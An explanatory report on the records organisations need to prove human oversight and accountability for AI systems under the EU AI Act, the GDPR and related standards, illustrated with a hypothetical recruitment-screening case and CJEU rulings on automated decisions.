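# Evidence of human oversight and accountability required by AI governance frameworks

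## What counts as evidence of oversight and accountability

AI governance frameworks are laws, standards and guidance documents that set out how organisations should manage the AI systems they build or use. They commonly require that people oversee the system and that someone answer for what it does. An organisation needs records to show an auditor, a regulator or a complainant that it met both requirements. Writing a policy on human review is quick, but proving a year later that a particular recruiter considered a particular application before rejecting it takes preparation that must start before the system goes live.

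### Five frameworks with different legal force

The EU AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, binds providers and deployers of AI systems. Providers are organisations that develop an AI system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces both definitions. The Act's main duties concern high-risk AI systems, which include those used for recruitment screening. For recruitment screening, these duties start on 2 December 2027, as set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

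The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also an EU law, has applied since May 2018 to organisations that process personal data, whether or not they use AI. The AI Act leaves it in force, so an employer that screens CVs with AI has to satisfy both.

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, for organisations of any size in any sector. NIST is revising it, in part because the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

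ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is a voluntary international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews with which an organisation runs its AI. A certification body can audit the system and issue a certificate. According to *ISO 42001 explained*, by the certification body DQS, the assessor examines the organisation's management system, so a certificate does not certify any single AI product.

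SOC 2 is an auditor's report based on a standard developed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). TechTarget's *What is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)?* describes the standard as voluntary. According to AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the examination is for companies that provide services to others and concerns security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. These categories do not include human oversight of AI.

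### The basic terms

Human oversight means that people can understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system, and that they actually do so. Under the AI Act, the ability and the practice are largely the responsibility of different organisations. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it (replace it with their own decision) and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign overseers who have the competence, training, authority and support for the job. An override button is therefore evidence about the provider, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the deployer has ever used it. One obvious reason they might not is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

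Accountability means being answerable for a system's conduct and able to show, with evidence, that one has met one's duties. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, connect accountability to auditability, the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards. They distinguish auditability from transparency, meaning the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, meaning whether people can follow how it arrives at an output. They count opacity among the main obstacles to auditing, but argue that an opaque system can still be auditable if its documentation, data and logs allow an outsider to check it against a standard. An employer using a screening system built on a model that nobody can fully explain may therefore be able to prove how it used a score even if it can't say why the model produced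 it.

The standards use the word "control" in two senses. To an auditor, a control is a measure an organisation operates to meet a requirement, such as a mandatory second review of rejections. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar definition ("measure that maintains and/or modifies risk"), with a note that controls may not always have the intended effect. Engineers use the word to mean comparing a system's output with the expected output and correcting the difference. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on logging in AI systems (ISO/IEC DIS 24970), uses the engineers' sense. An organisation that maps its logs to an auditor's list of controls can easily confuse the two.

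A log is a store of recorded events. Each entry records one event with its time, source and content, for instance that a certain recruiter rejected a certain application at 14:07. An audit trail is a set of linked records from which a reviewer can reconstruct what happened, in what order and on whose authority. The draft logging standard does not define "audit trail", but it requires logging functions to make connections between events traceable where risk management calls for it and the technology allows it. In hiring, the links often have to run across several systems. The score may be in the provider's software and the recruiter's decision in the employer's applicant database, while the recruiter's authority to decide rests on a staffing document that is not usually considered a log.

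Monitoring is the continuing observation of a system's behaviour, outputs and context, by people or automated tools, to notice departures from what the organisation expects. It requires a person or program to examine the information and somebody who can act on the result, whereas a log accumulates even if nobody reads it. Monitoring also affects what is worth recording because, according to the ISO/IEC draft, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running".

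### Designed, operated, worked

Evidence about a control can support three claims: that the organisation designed it, that it operated, and that it worked. Suppose an employer requires a second recruiter to review every rejection that its screening system recommends before the rejection letter is sent. The written policy, the training material and the provider's instructions are evidence of design. Log entries and review records showing that a second recruiter opened each file and reached a decision are evidence of operation. Evidence that the review worked requires measuring its results. For example, the employer could give a random sample of rejected applications to experienced recruiters who cannot see the system's recommendation, and count how many of those applicants they would have invited.

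The frameworks draw parts of this distinction themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 separates documentation, which an organisation creates to operate, from records, which are evidence of results achieved. Its definition of effectiveness covers both whether planned activities took place and whether the planned results followed. A SOC 2 type 2 report contains the auditor's opinion on the design of the controls and on whether they worked throughout a period, while a type 1 report covers only design. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the design of security controls as of 1 August 2025 on a platform that this AI-testing organisation runs, and offers no evidence on whether the controls operated after that date.

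Evidence of operating effectiveness is close to outcome evidence but can fall short of it. An auditor tests a control against criteria, which in a SOC 2 examination include the company's commitments to its customers. If the company committed only to having a second person review each recommended rejection, a complete set of review records may satisfy that commitment, even if the reviewer always agreed with the machine and was often wrong to do so.

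Suppose a hiring system recommends rejecting 8,000 of 10,000 applications, and recruiters override 80 of those recommendations, or 1%. The logs prove that overrides happen, but not that recruiters catch most of the system's mistakes. If 80 of the 8,000 recommendations were mistaken, the recruiters may have caught every one, but if 800 were mistaken, they missed at least 720 and the review was mostly a formality. The log would look the same in both cases, so telling which one occurred requires a separate measurement of the error rate.

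The European Commission treats human review that exists only formally as a realistic possibility. One of its hypothetical examples of high-risk employment systems is a background-check tool whose output heavily influences which candidates advance, even though human review is formally part of the process. In another, a ride-hailing platform formally has human oversight of drivers' pay, but appeals rarely change anything.

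Records can also be missing where the outcomes are good. An employer whose shortlists are fair and accurate, but who kept no review records, cannot show that oversight contributed to those results. This is probably common. Verma and colleagues write that developers regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, and that organisations often lack effective logging.

### The running case: one rejected application

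A hypothetical case makes the frameworks easier to compare. A provider sells a recruitment-screening system to an employer, the deployer, which uses it on 10,000 applications a year, or about 40 each working day. The system compares each application with the job description, scores it from 0 to 100 and recommends inviting or rejecting the applicant. A recruiter sees the score and recommendation, then decides.

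That last step does not take the system out of the high-risk category. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications". The European Commission gives a very similar example, a ranking tool whose users "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* draws the same conclusion for employers from the Commission's draft guidelines. Human involvement counts towards a lower classification only where it helps to show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, or that the system just improves work a person has already completed. Software that only organises CVs into a searchable database would qualify for the lower classification.

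Suppose a woman applies for a logistics planner job in March 2028, when the duties for high-risk AI systems apply. An AI system gives her a score of 41 and recommends rejection. A recruiter confirms the recommendation forty seconds later, and she receives a standard rejection email that evening. In forty seconds, the recruiter could have read a short CV attentively or clicked without reading anything. An auditor, an authority and the applicant might each have questions about the confirmation.

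| Who asks | Question | Record that could answer it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Was there a rule on reviewing recommended rejections on that date? | Dated policy | Design |
| Auditor | Did this recruiter have the required training and authority? | Training and staffing records | Operation |
| Auditor | Did the review take place here, and on the other applications in the sample? | Log entries, review records | Operation |
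| Auditor | Could anyone have changed those entries afterwards? | Access records, integrity checks on the log | Design and operation |
| Authority | Which version of the system produced the score, and had the provider shown that it met the Act's requirements? | Version record, conformity assessment file | Design and operation |
| Authority | Did the employer use the system as the provider instructed? | Instructions for use, configuration history | Design and operation |
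| Authority | Do mistaken rejections fall more heavily on some groups? | Error rates by group | Outcome |
| Applicant | Did an AI system play a part, and what did it recommend? | Notice to applicants, log entry with the score | Operation |
| Applicant | What counted against me? | The recruiter's reasons, written at the time | Operation |
| Applicant | Did a person read my application? | Review record | Operation |

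The auditor treats this applicant's application as one item in a sample, checking whether the control operated on it as it should have on every application. Which company the auditor examines depends on the engagement. A SOC 2 examination would concern the provider because that company sells a service, while an ISO/IEC 42001 audit could cover the management system of either company. The employer's own internal auditors could examine the recruiters' work directly, but Verma and colleagues point out that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible and independent. The applicant is unlikely to see a SOC 2 report because the AICPA restricts its use to parties with sufficient knowledge of the system, such as customers, business partners and some regulators.

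An authority starts from the legal requirements and can compel answers. Deployers must cooperate with the authorities that enforce the Act. Under the 2026 amendment, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can also obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act. To investigate suspected discrimination, such a body would need scores and decisions for a large share of the 10,000 applications, not just the file on one woman. It would also need data on applicants' sex or ethnic origin, which the employer may never have collected.

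The applicant's questions are about her own case, so a good average result does not answer them. The employer has to tell her that it uses the system on her application. If the rejection affects her significantly and she considers that it harmed her fundamental rights, the European Commission's *Article 86* entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. That right has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply later, so it is doubtful that an applicant could do much with the right before December 2027.

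The GDPR may give her a further claim if the decision counts as automated. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, cites the opinion of Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, that a person is entitled to know the reasons for a result as well as the method. The consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A score of 41 and a forty-second gap between two log entries would hardly enable her to do that. If the recruiter wrote down no reason in March, any explanation the employer gives her months later is a reconstruction, and neither she nor an authority has much to test it against.

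## What the EU AI Act requires of records and human oversight

The EU AI Act places most record-keeping duties on the provider of an AI system. The employer that rejected the logistics planner has fewer duties, and what several of them require depends on the instructions that came with the system. The employer's ability to answer her therefore depends partly on decisions the provider made before she applied.

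### Dates and the 2026 amendment

The duties for recruitment screening were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is an amending law that took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, including recruitment screening, must now comply from 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they belong to a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device, must comply from 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the duties were postponed because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

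Under Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. In March 2028, an employer using a screening system launched in November 2027 and unchanged since may therefore have no duties to the rejected applicant under these articles, although the GDPR would still apply. For this reason, the running case involves a provider that launched its system in January 2028.

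The amendment postponed the duties but changed few of them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is the law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, so readers can check each article.

| Article | Duty | Who owes it in the running case | Wording changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Write technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date | Provider | Yes, small mid-caps may use a simplified form |
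| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Provider | No |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Provider | No |
| 17 | Run a quality management system, including an accountability framework | Provider | Yes, small mid-caps may scale it to their size |
| 18 | Keep the documentation for ten years | Provider | No |
| 19 | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Provider | No |
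| 21 | Give authorities documents and access to logs | Provider | No |
| 26 | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls, inform applicants | Employer | No |
| 86 | Explain an individual decision | Employer | No |
| 99 | Pay fines for breaches | Both | Yes, with one new ground for fines and a lower ceiling for small mid-caps |

Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but are not yet large.

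The Act's AI literacy rule, which is not in the table, has also changed. It used to require every provider and deployer to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It now requires them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. This could mislead employers, because Article 26 did not change. The people who oversee a high-risk system, such as recruiters who review scores, still need the necessary competence and training, which goes beyond a general introduction to AI.

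### What the system must be able to log

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically for its whole lifetime. A recruitment system's log must capture events relevant to three purposes named in the article, but the article doesn't specify which fields to record or what file format to use.

The log's first purpose is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. In the running case, an update to the scoring model or a new threshold for recommending rejection would be an obvious event to log, since either could be such a change. The log must also support the provider's monitoring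 after launch, which Article 72 requires, and the employer's monitoring under Article 26.

Article 12 does not settle whether a recruiter's decisions belong in this log. A provider that logs only scores could argue that they don't, because the article concerns the traceability of the system's functioning and a recruiter is not part of the system. The argument for including the decisions seems stronger, because overrides are one of the few signs that a recommendation was wrong, and it is hard to see how the employer could monitor a recommendation system without them.

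Article 12 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, meaning systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing faces or other features with a database. Their logs must contain at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data for which the search produced a match
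- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Even this list requires the input data only where there was a match, so if a search misses somebody who is in the database, the image need not be kept for anyone to examine. On human oversight, though, the list goes further than anything the Act requires for hiring, and it is the only part of Article 12 that requires the log to include a person's identity.

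### How long the records last

The provider must write the technical documentation before putting the system on the market. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those for logging and oversight, clearly enough for an authority to assess compliance. Article 18 requires the provider to keep it available to authorities for ten years after launch, along with the documentation of its quality management system and its declaration that the AI system conforms to the Act. The provider must also keep any decisions an outside assessment body made about the AI system.

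The minimum retention period is much shorter for logs than for documentation. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. In the running case, the provider must keep its documentation until January 2038, but the log entry for the applicant's score of 41 could lawfully be deleted in September 2028. If she asked for an explanation that November, the provider would still have a full description of how the system scores applications in general but might have no record of how it scored hers.

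Keeping logs for only the six-month minimum is risky for an employer, for two reasons. First, the Act requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and an authority could reasonably find that hiring calls for longer, because a rejected applicant may take months to learn that others had the same experience. Second, Article 86, on explanations, sets no deadline for the applicant's request. The GDPR governs how far the employer may extend the period.

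Article 18 requires each EU country to decide how documentation stays available to authorities if a provider goes bankrupt or closes down, but Article 19 has no such rule for logs. An employer that buys from a young company and leaves all the logs with it could lose them if the company fails.

### What authorities can obtain

If an authority makes a reasoned request, Article 21 requires the provider to give it all the information and documentation needed to establish that the system conforms to the Act. The provider must also give the authority access to any automatically generated logs the provider controls. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU who can supply the same material. Article 21 does not cover deployers, but they still have a general duty to cooperate with authorities.

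The amendment also put some providers under the supervision of the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. This applies when the same company or corporate group developed both the screening system and the general-purpose AI model underneath it. The rule has exceptions, but employment systems are not among them. The AI Office can order the provider to give access to the system, explain it, and retain all data and documents needed for an assessment. A retention order would stop the provider from deleting logs after the six months. The employer stays under its national authority unless it belongs to the same group as the provider.

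### The five abilities of an overseer

Article 14 requires a high-risk system to reach the deployer in a form that enables the people who oversee it to do five things. The European Commission publishes the full wording. Applied to the recruiter in the running case, they come to this:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. If it tends to misread foreign job titles, the recruiter needs some way of knowing that, and of noticing when scores suddenly fall after an update.
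- Remain aware of automation bias. The article singles out systems that provide recommendations for human decisions, which is exactly what a screening system does.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 41 might be a percentile among this year's applicants, an estimated chance of success in the job or just a count of matching keywords, and each would justify a different decision.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal matters if the system can send the rejection email before anybody looks.
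- Intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state. For a screening system, a safe state presumably means that unread applications wait in a queue and do not go out as rejections.

All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the product, for example by hiding the recommendation until the recruiter has noted a first impression. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as checking a sample of rejections each week.

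Article 14 does not specify how many outputs a person must examine or how long an examination should take, and it does not require a record of the examination. The provision on automation bias is especially weak here, since it requires only that the overseer can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. A provider could point to an on-screen warning to show compliance, but Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether recruiters still notice that warning after the first week.

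Remote biometric identification again has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it treats two checks as disproportionate. The rule produces proper evidence of oversight because the logging list requires the system's log to identify the people who verified the result. In the earlier recruitment example, one recruiter would have been enough under the Act, but the employer's own policy added a second to review every recommended rejection.

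### What the employer has to do

Under Article 26, overseers need competence, training, authority and support, and each requires a different record. Training is the easiest to document, since most companies keep attendance lists. To show authority, the employer could produce a written rule that recruiters may invite an applicant against the system's recommendation without asking a manager.

The Act does not define "support", but it must surely include time. A recruiter who reviews 40 applications each working day would spend under half an hour at forty seconds each, or three hours and twenty minutes at five minutes each. If the staffing plan allows thirty minutes a day for the task, the plan is evidence that the employer did not provide the necessary support.

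The text on the European Commission's page also requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions when using and monitoring the system. Article 13 lists what these instructions must contain, including the oversight measures, the tested level of accuracy and, where relevant, a description of how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. If the instructions require recruiters to write down a reason for each rejection, the employer must take measures to ensure that they do. Nothing else in Article 26 clearly requires written reasons, and a provider that wants to sell an easy-to-use product has a motive to leave this requirement out of the instructions.

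The same gap affects storage. The employer must keep the logs that the high-risk system generates automatically, which include the score. But the recruiter's decision is often held in a separate applicant database, which may not be an AI system. The Act's retention rule may therefore not cover the record that best shows a person considered the application.

The employer must make sure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them. Because it writes the job descriptions, the employer, not the provider, would be responsible if a logistics planner's application were scored against an outdated description. The employer must also tell applicants about the system. If existing staff will be subject to it too, for instance when they apply for internal vacancies, the employer must inform them and their representatives before the system is used.

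A private employer does not normally have to carry out the Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment, which includes a description of how human oversight works in practice. A city council that used the same screening system would have to do one before first use and send the results to the authority.

### How an employer can become the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider, with all of the provider's obligations, if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that then remains high-risk, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The third is probably the easiest to do by accident. For example, a company changes the intended purpose in this way if it takes a general-purpose AI system that was not sold as a hiring tool and uses it to rank CVs. The company would then be responsible for the technical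 documentation, logging functions and oversight design.

In each of these cases, the original provider no longer counts as the system's provider but must help the new one. Under the amendment, this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. Sellers of general-purpose systems have a strong incentive to include this restriction in their terms, and an employer that overlooks it could become responsible for documenting a system without being able to see how it works.

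### Who answers for the system

Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The framework must cover every other element of the quality system, including data management, testing, monitoring after launch, incident reports and record-keeping. An authority could therefore ask the provider who was responsible for approving a particular update and expect a written answer. The provider decides which roles to create, and a small company can have fewer of them.

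The Act has no equivalent for deployers. Article 26 requires the employer to assign overseers, but not to name a manager who is accountable for how they do their work. The recruiter who confirmed the rejection in forty seconds is easy to identify, but the Act does not require a record of who decided to give recruiters thirty minutes a day for these reviews. That decision may have mattered more.

The applicant's right to an explanation under Article 86 gives her no claim against the provider, even though only the provider may know why the system produced a 41. The employer has to rely on the instructions for use to explain and interpret outputs, and Article 13 requires some of that information only "where applicable". Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so part of her claim may rest on the GDPR instead. Separately,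 Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, and she would not need to receive an explanation first.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out a more detailed scheme for developers of the largest general-purpose AI models. Its Commitment 8 covers who in the company is responsible for systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment's three measures. A company has to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance, and describe the allocation in its published or internal safety framework. It also has to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power,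 and promote a healthy risk culture. The analysis concentrates on the four responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification, and offers a checklist for them.

Commitment 8 is stricter than Article 17 because it specifies the roles and requires resources for them. A job title without staff or information would not satisfy it. If the screening system is built on one of these models, the developer's files could show who was responsible for systemic risks from the model, but they would not help establish who was responsible for a hiring decision at one employer.

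### When a cloud supplier holds the logs

Both retention duties apply only to logs "under their control", a phrase the Act does not define. If the provider runs the screening system on rented servers and the cloud supplier deletes log entries after 90 days by default, the entry from mid-March would be gone by mid-June, well before the required six months had passed.

Control of a log more plausibly means being able to decide how long it is kept, or to retrieve a copy, than physically possessing it. If control meant physical possession, nobody would have had to keep the entry, because Articles 19 and 26 don't bind the cloud supplier, which is neither the provider nor the deployer of the screening system. Any company could then avoid the duty by renting storage. On the more plausible reading, the provider had control because it could have changed the 90-day setting, and it breached Article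 19 by not doing so. The employer sees only a page of scores, so it controls at most what it has exported.

If the employer instead rents the servers and installs the software there, the employer controls the log and has to keep it. The provider may have no access to the log, in which case an authority that approached the provider under Article 21 would get the documentation but no log entries. If both companies can retrieve the log, both have to keep it.

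Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party whose AI models, tools or services the system uses. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and assistance that the provider needs to comply. This requirement seems to apply to a cloud service that stores the system's logs. The amendment made a breach of this duty punishable with a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models.

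The law does not entitle the employer to such an agreement. The article exists to help the provider comply, and nothing in Article 26 entitles a deployer to a copy of logs that somebody else controls. The employer therefore has to negotiate for a copy before it signs a contract with the provider. The contract should at least fix the retention period, allow exports in a readable format, suspend deletion when a complaint arrives, and require the provider to hand over the logs when the contract ends. The amended Act now requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which may help, and it would be useful for them to explain what "control" means.

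### The fines

Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Article 99 Penalties*, Springlex's online copy of the article. These fines apply to breaches of the provider's obligations under Article 16, which covers most of the duties described above: logging and oversight design, the quality management system, ten-year document retention and six-month log retention. The deployer's duties under Article 26 are in the same tier, as Agent Liability EU, a website on liability for AI, also notes.

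The higher tier of fines, EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover, is for practices that Article 5 prohibits, which since the amendment include systems for generating intimate images of people without their consent. Papers on AI compliance sometimes wrongly quote these figures for failures such as missing logs.

For a provider with a turnover of EUR 2 billion, the maximum fine for a logging failure is EUR 60 million. For a small mid-cap, the amendment sets the maximum at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, instead of the higher, so a company with a turnover of EUR 100 million risks at most EUR 3 million. Article 99 also sets a separate fine for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which could apply to an organisation that fills gaps in its records after receiving a request.

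Article 86 is not among the provisions listed under the EUR 15 million tier of fines. EU countries must set their own penalties for other infringements, so the penalty for an employer that refuses to explain a rejection may depend on which country it is in.

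## What the GDPR requires, and the limits it sets on logs

The GDPR protects the rejected logistics planner's data whether or not the AI Act covers the system that scored her. It requires the employer to prove that it handled her data lawfully, so the employer needs records. Those records contain personal data about her and the recruiter, so the GDPR also limits what they may include and how long the employer may keep them.

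### The employer has to prove compliance

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For job applications, that is the employer. A provider that runs the screening software for the employer is usually a processor, which may use the data only on the employer's instructions. If the provider also trains its own models on the applications, it becomes a controller for that use.

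Under the basic principles in Article 5, a controller must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, for specified purposes, and keep the data accurate and secure. It may use only the data it needs (data minimisation) and may keep them in identifiable form only as long as it needs them (storage limitation). Article 5(2), the accountability principle, requires the controller to "be able to demonstrate compliance" with these principles. Article 24 also requires it to take technical and organisational measures suited to the risks, and to update them where necessary.

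The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the employer. If a job applicant complains to a data protection authority that nobody read her application, the employer has to show how it reached the decision, and missing records count against it. If she sued for compensation, she would still have to prove that she suffered damage. Fines for breaching the GDPR's principles can reach EUR 20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than the AI Act's maximum for missing logs.

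The AI Act gives the employer no right to logs that the provider controls, but the GDPR also helps fill this gap. Article 28 requires a contract between the controller (the employer) and the processor (the provider). The contract must require the provider to help the employer answer applicants' requests and to either return or delete the personal data, as the employer chooses, when the service ends.

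### Processing records and impact assessments

Article 30 requires an organisation to keep an inventory of its processing. The entry for recruitment screening would list the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, it would also give deletion periods and security measures. The entry is evidence of design only, since it contains nothing about individual job applications. But an authority can compare the stated deletion period with the age of the oldest record in the log to check whether the organisation is following it.

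Small organisations are exempt from keeping the record, but the exemption rarely helps with hiring. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it covers organisations with under 250 people only if their processing is occasional. An employer that screens applications all year therefore needs the record whatever its size. According to the privacy association IAPP, an EU simplification package called Omnibus IV would extend the exemption to companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, within certain financial limits, unless their processing is likely to create a high risk. Scoring job applicants would probably count as high-risk, so the wider exemption would not cover it. Parliament adopted the package in November 2026, but according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still had to adopt it formally.

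Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. This includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people used as a basis for decisions that significantly affect them. The evaluation doesn't have to be the sole basis, so the employer needs an assessment even though a recruiter makes the final decision. The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to applicants and the measures against them. Private employers do not normally have to carry out the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, so this may be the only document in which the law requires them to consider those risks before they start using the system.

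### When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble cites "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition, so it protects applicants even if they never object.

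The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

The main regulatory guidance is a 2018 set of guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board. One example in the guidelines is a company that receives tens of thousands of applications for a single vacancy and may need to sift them automatically because it has no practical alternative. An employer that receives 40 applications a day across all its vacancies would struggle to make that argument.

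According to the guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the system's output without any real influence on the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, the company should also record in its impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

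To prove that its recruiters meet this standard, the employer could use the training and authority records that the AI Act already makes necessary. It also needs log entries showing that the recruiter opened the CV and not just the page with the score, and it needs a reason that the recruiter wrote before the rejection went out. If the log shows that the recruiter never opened the CV, the employer has almost no case. If the recruiter had the CV open for forty seconds, the case is harder to judge, and a specific written reason such as "no experience with shift planning" would help the employer considerably.

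### SCHUFA: when the score is itself the decision

The leading judgment on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used and their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

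The CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which produced the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank could not because it generally lacks the information.

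In the running case, recruiters follow 99% of the recommended rejections, which looks uncomfortably close to "almost all cases". *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a Law360 article, takes the judgment to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference because the banks nearly always followed the score.

That reading may go too far. The CJEU did not set a percentage or examine what bank employees did with the scores, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced them automatically, as a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. A recruiter who reads every application carefully will also agree with a good system most of the time. The employer's best defence is therefore evidence that recruiters judge independently, such as first impressions they recorded before seeing the score. Without such evidence, a 99% agreement rate leaves the employer at legal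 risk.

Responsibility for the score also differs. SCHUFA scored people for its own business and was a controller. A provider that scores applications on the employer's instructions is normally a processor, so the employer would be responsible for both the score and the rejection.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a company must explain

Article 15 gives everyone the right to access their personal data. The applicant can therefore ask for her score, the recommendation and the recruiter's comments about her, whether or not the decision was automated. The employer normally has one month to reply. If the decision was solely automated, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

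The CJEU settled what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing EUR 10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, to explain the logic behind it. The company claimed that this was a trade secret and lost in court in 2019, but still gave her no further information. What she already had suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that she needed the data used, the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this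 information.

The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. If an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give that material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. A national rule that normally excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake is unlawful.

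For an employer, the words "actually applied" matter most, because they mean it needs a record of what the system did at the time. Suppose the provider has updated its model twice since March. Rescoring the application in November might give 52 instead of 41, and explaining the 52 would not explain the original score. To tell the applicant that two more years of planning experience would have earned her an invitation, the employer needs the input data, the cut-off score and access to the March version of the model, which the provider usually holds.

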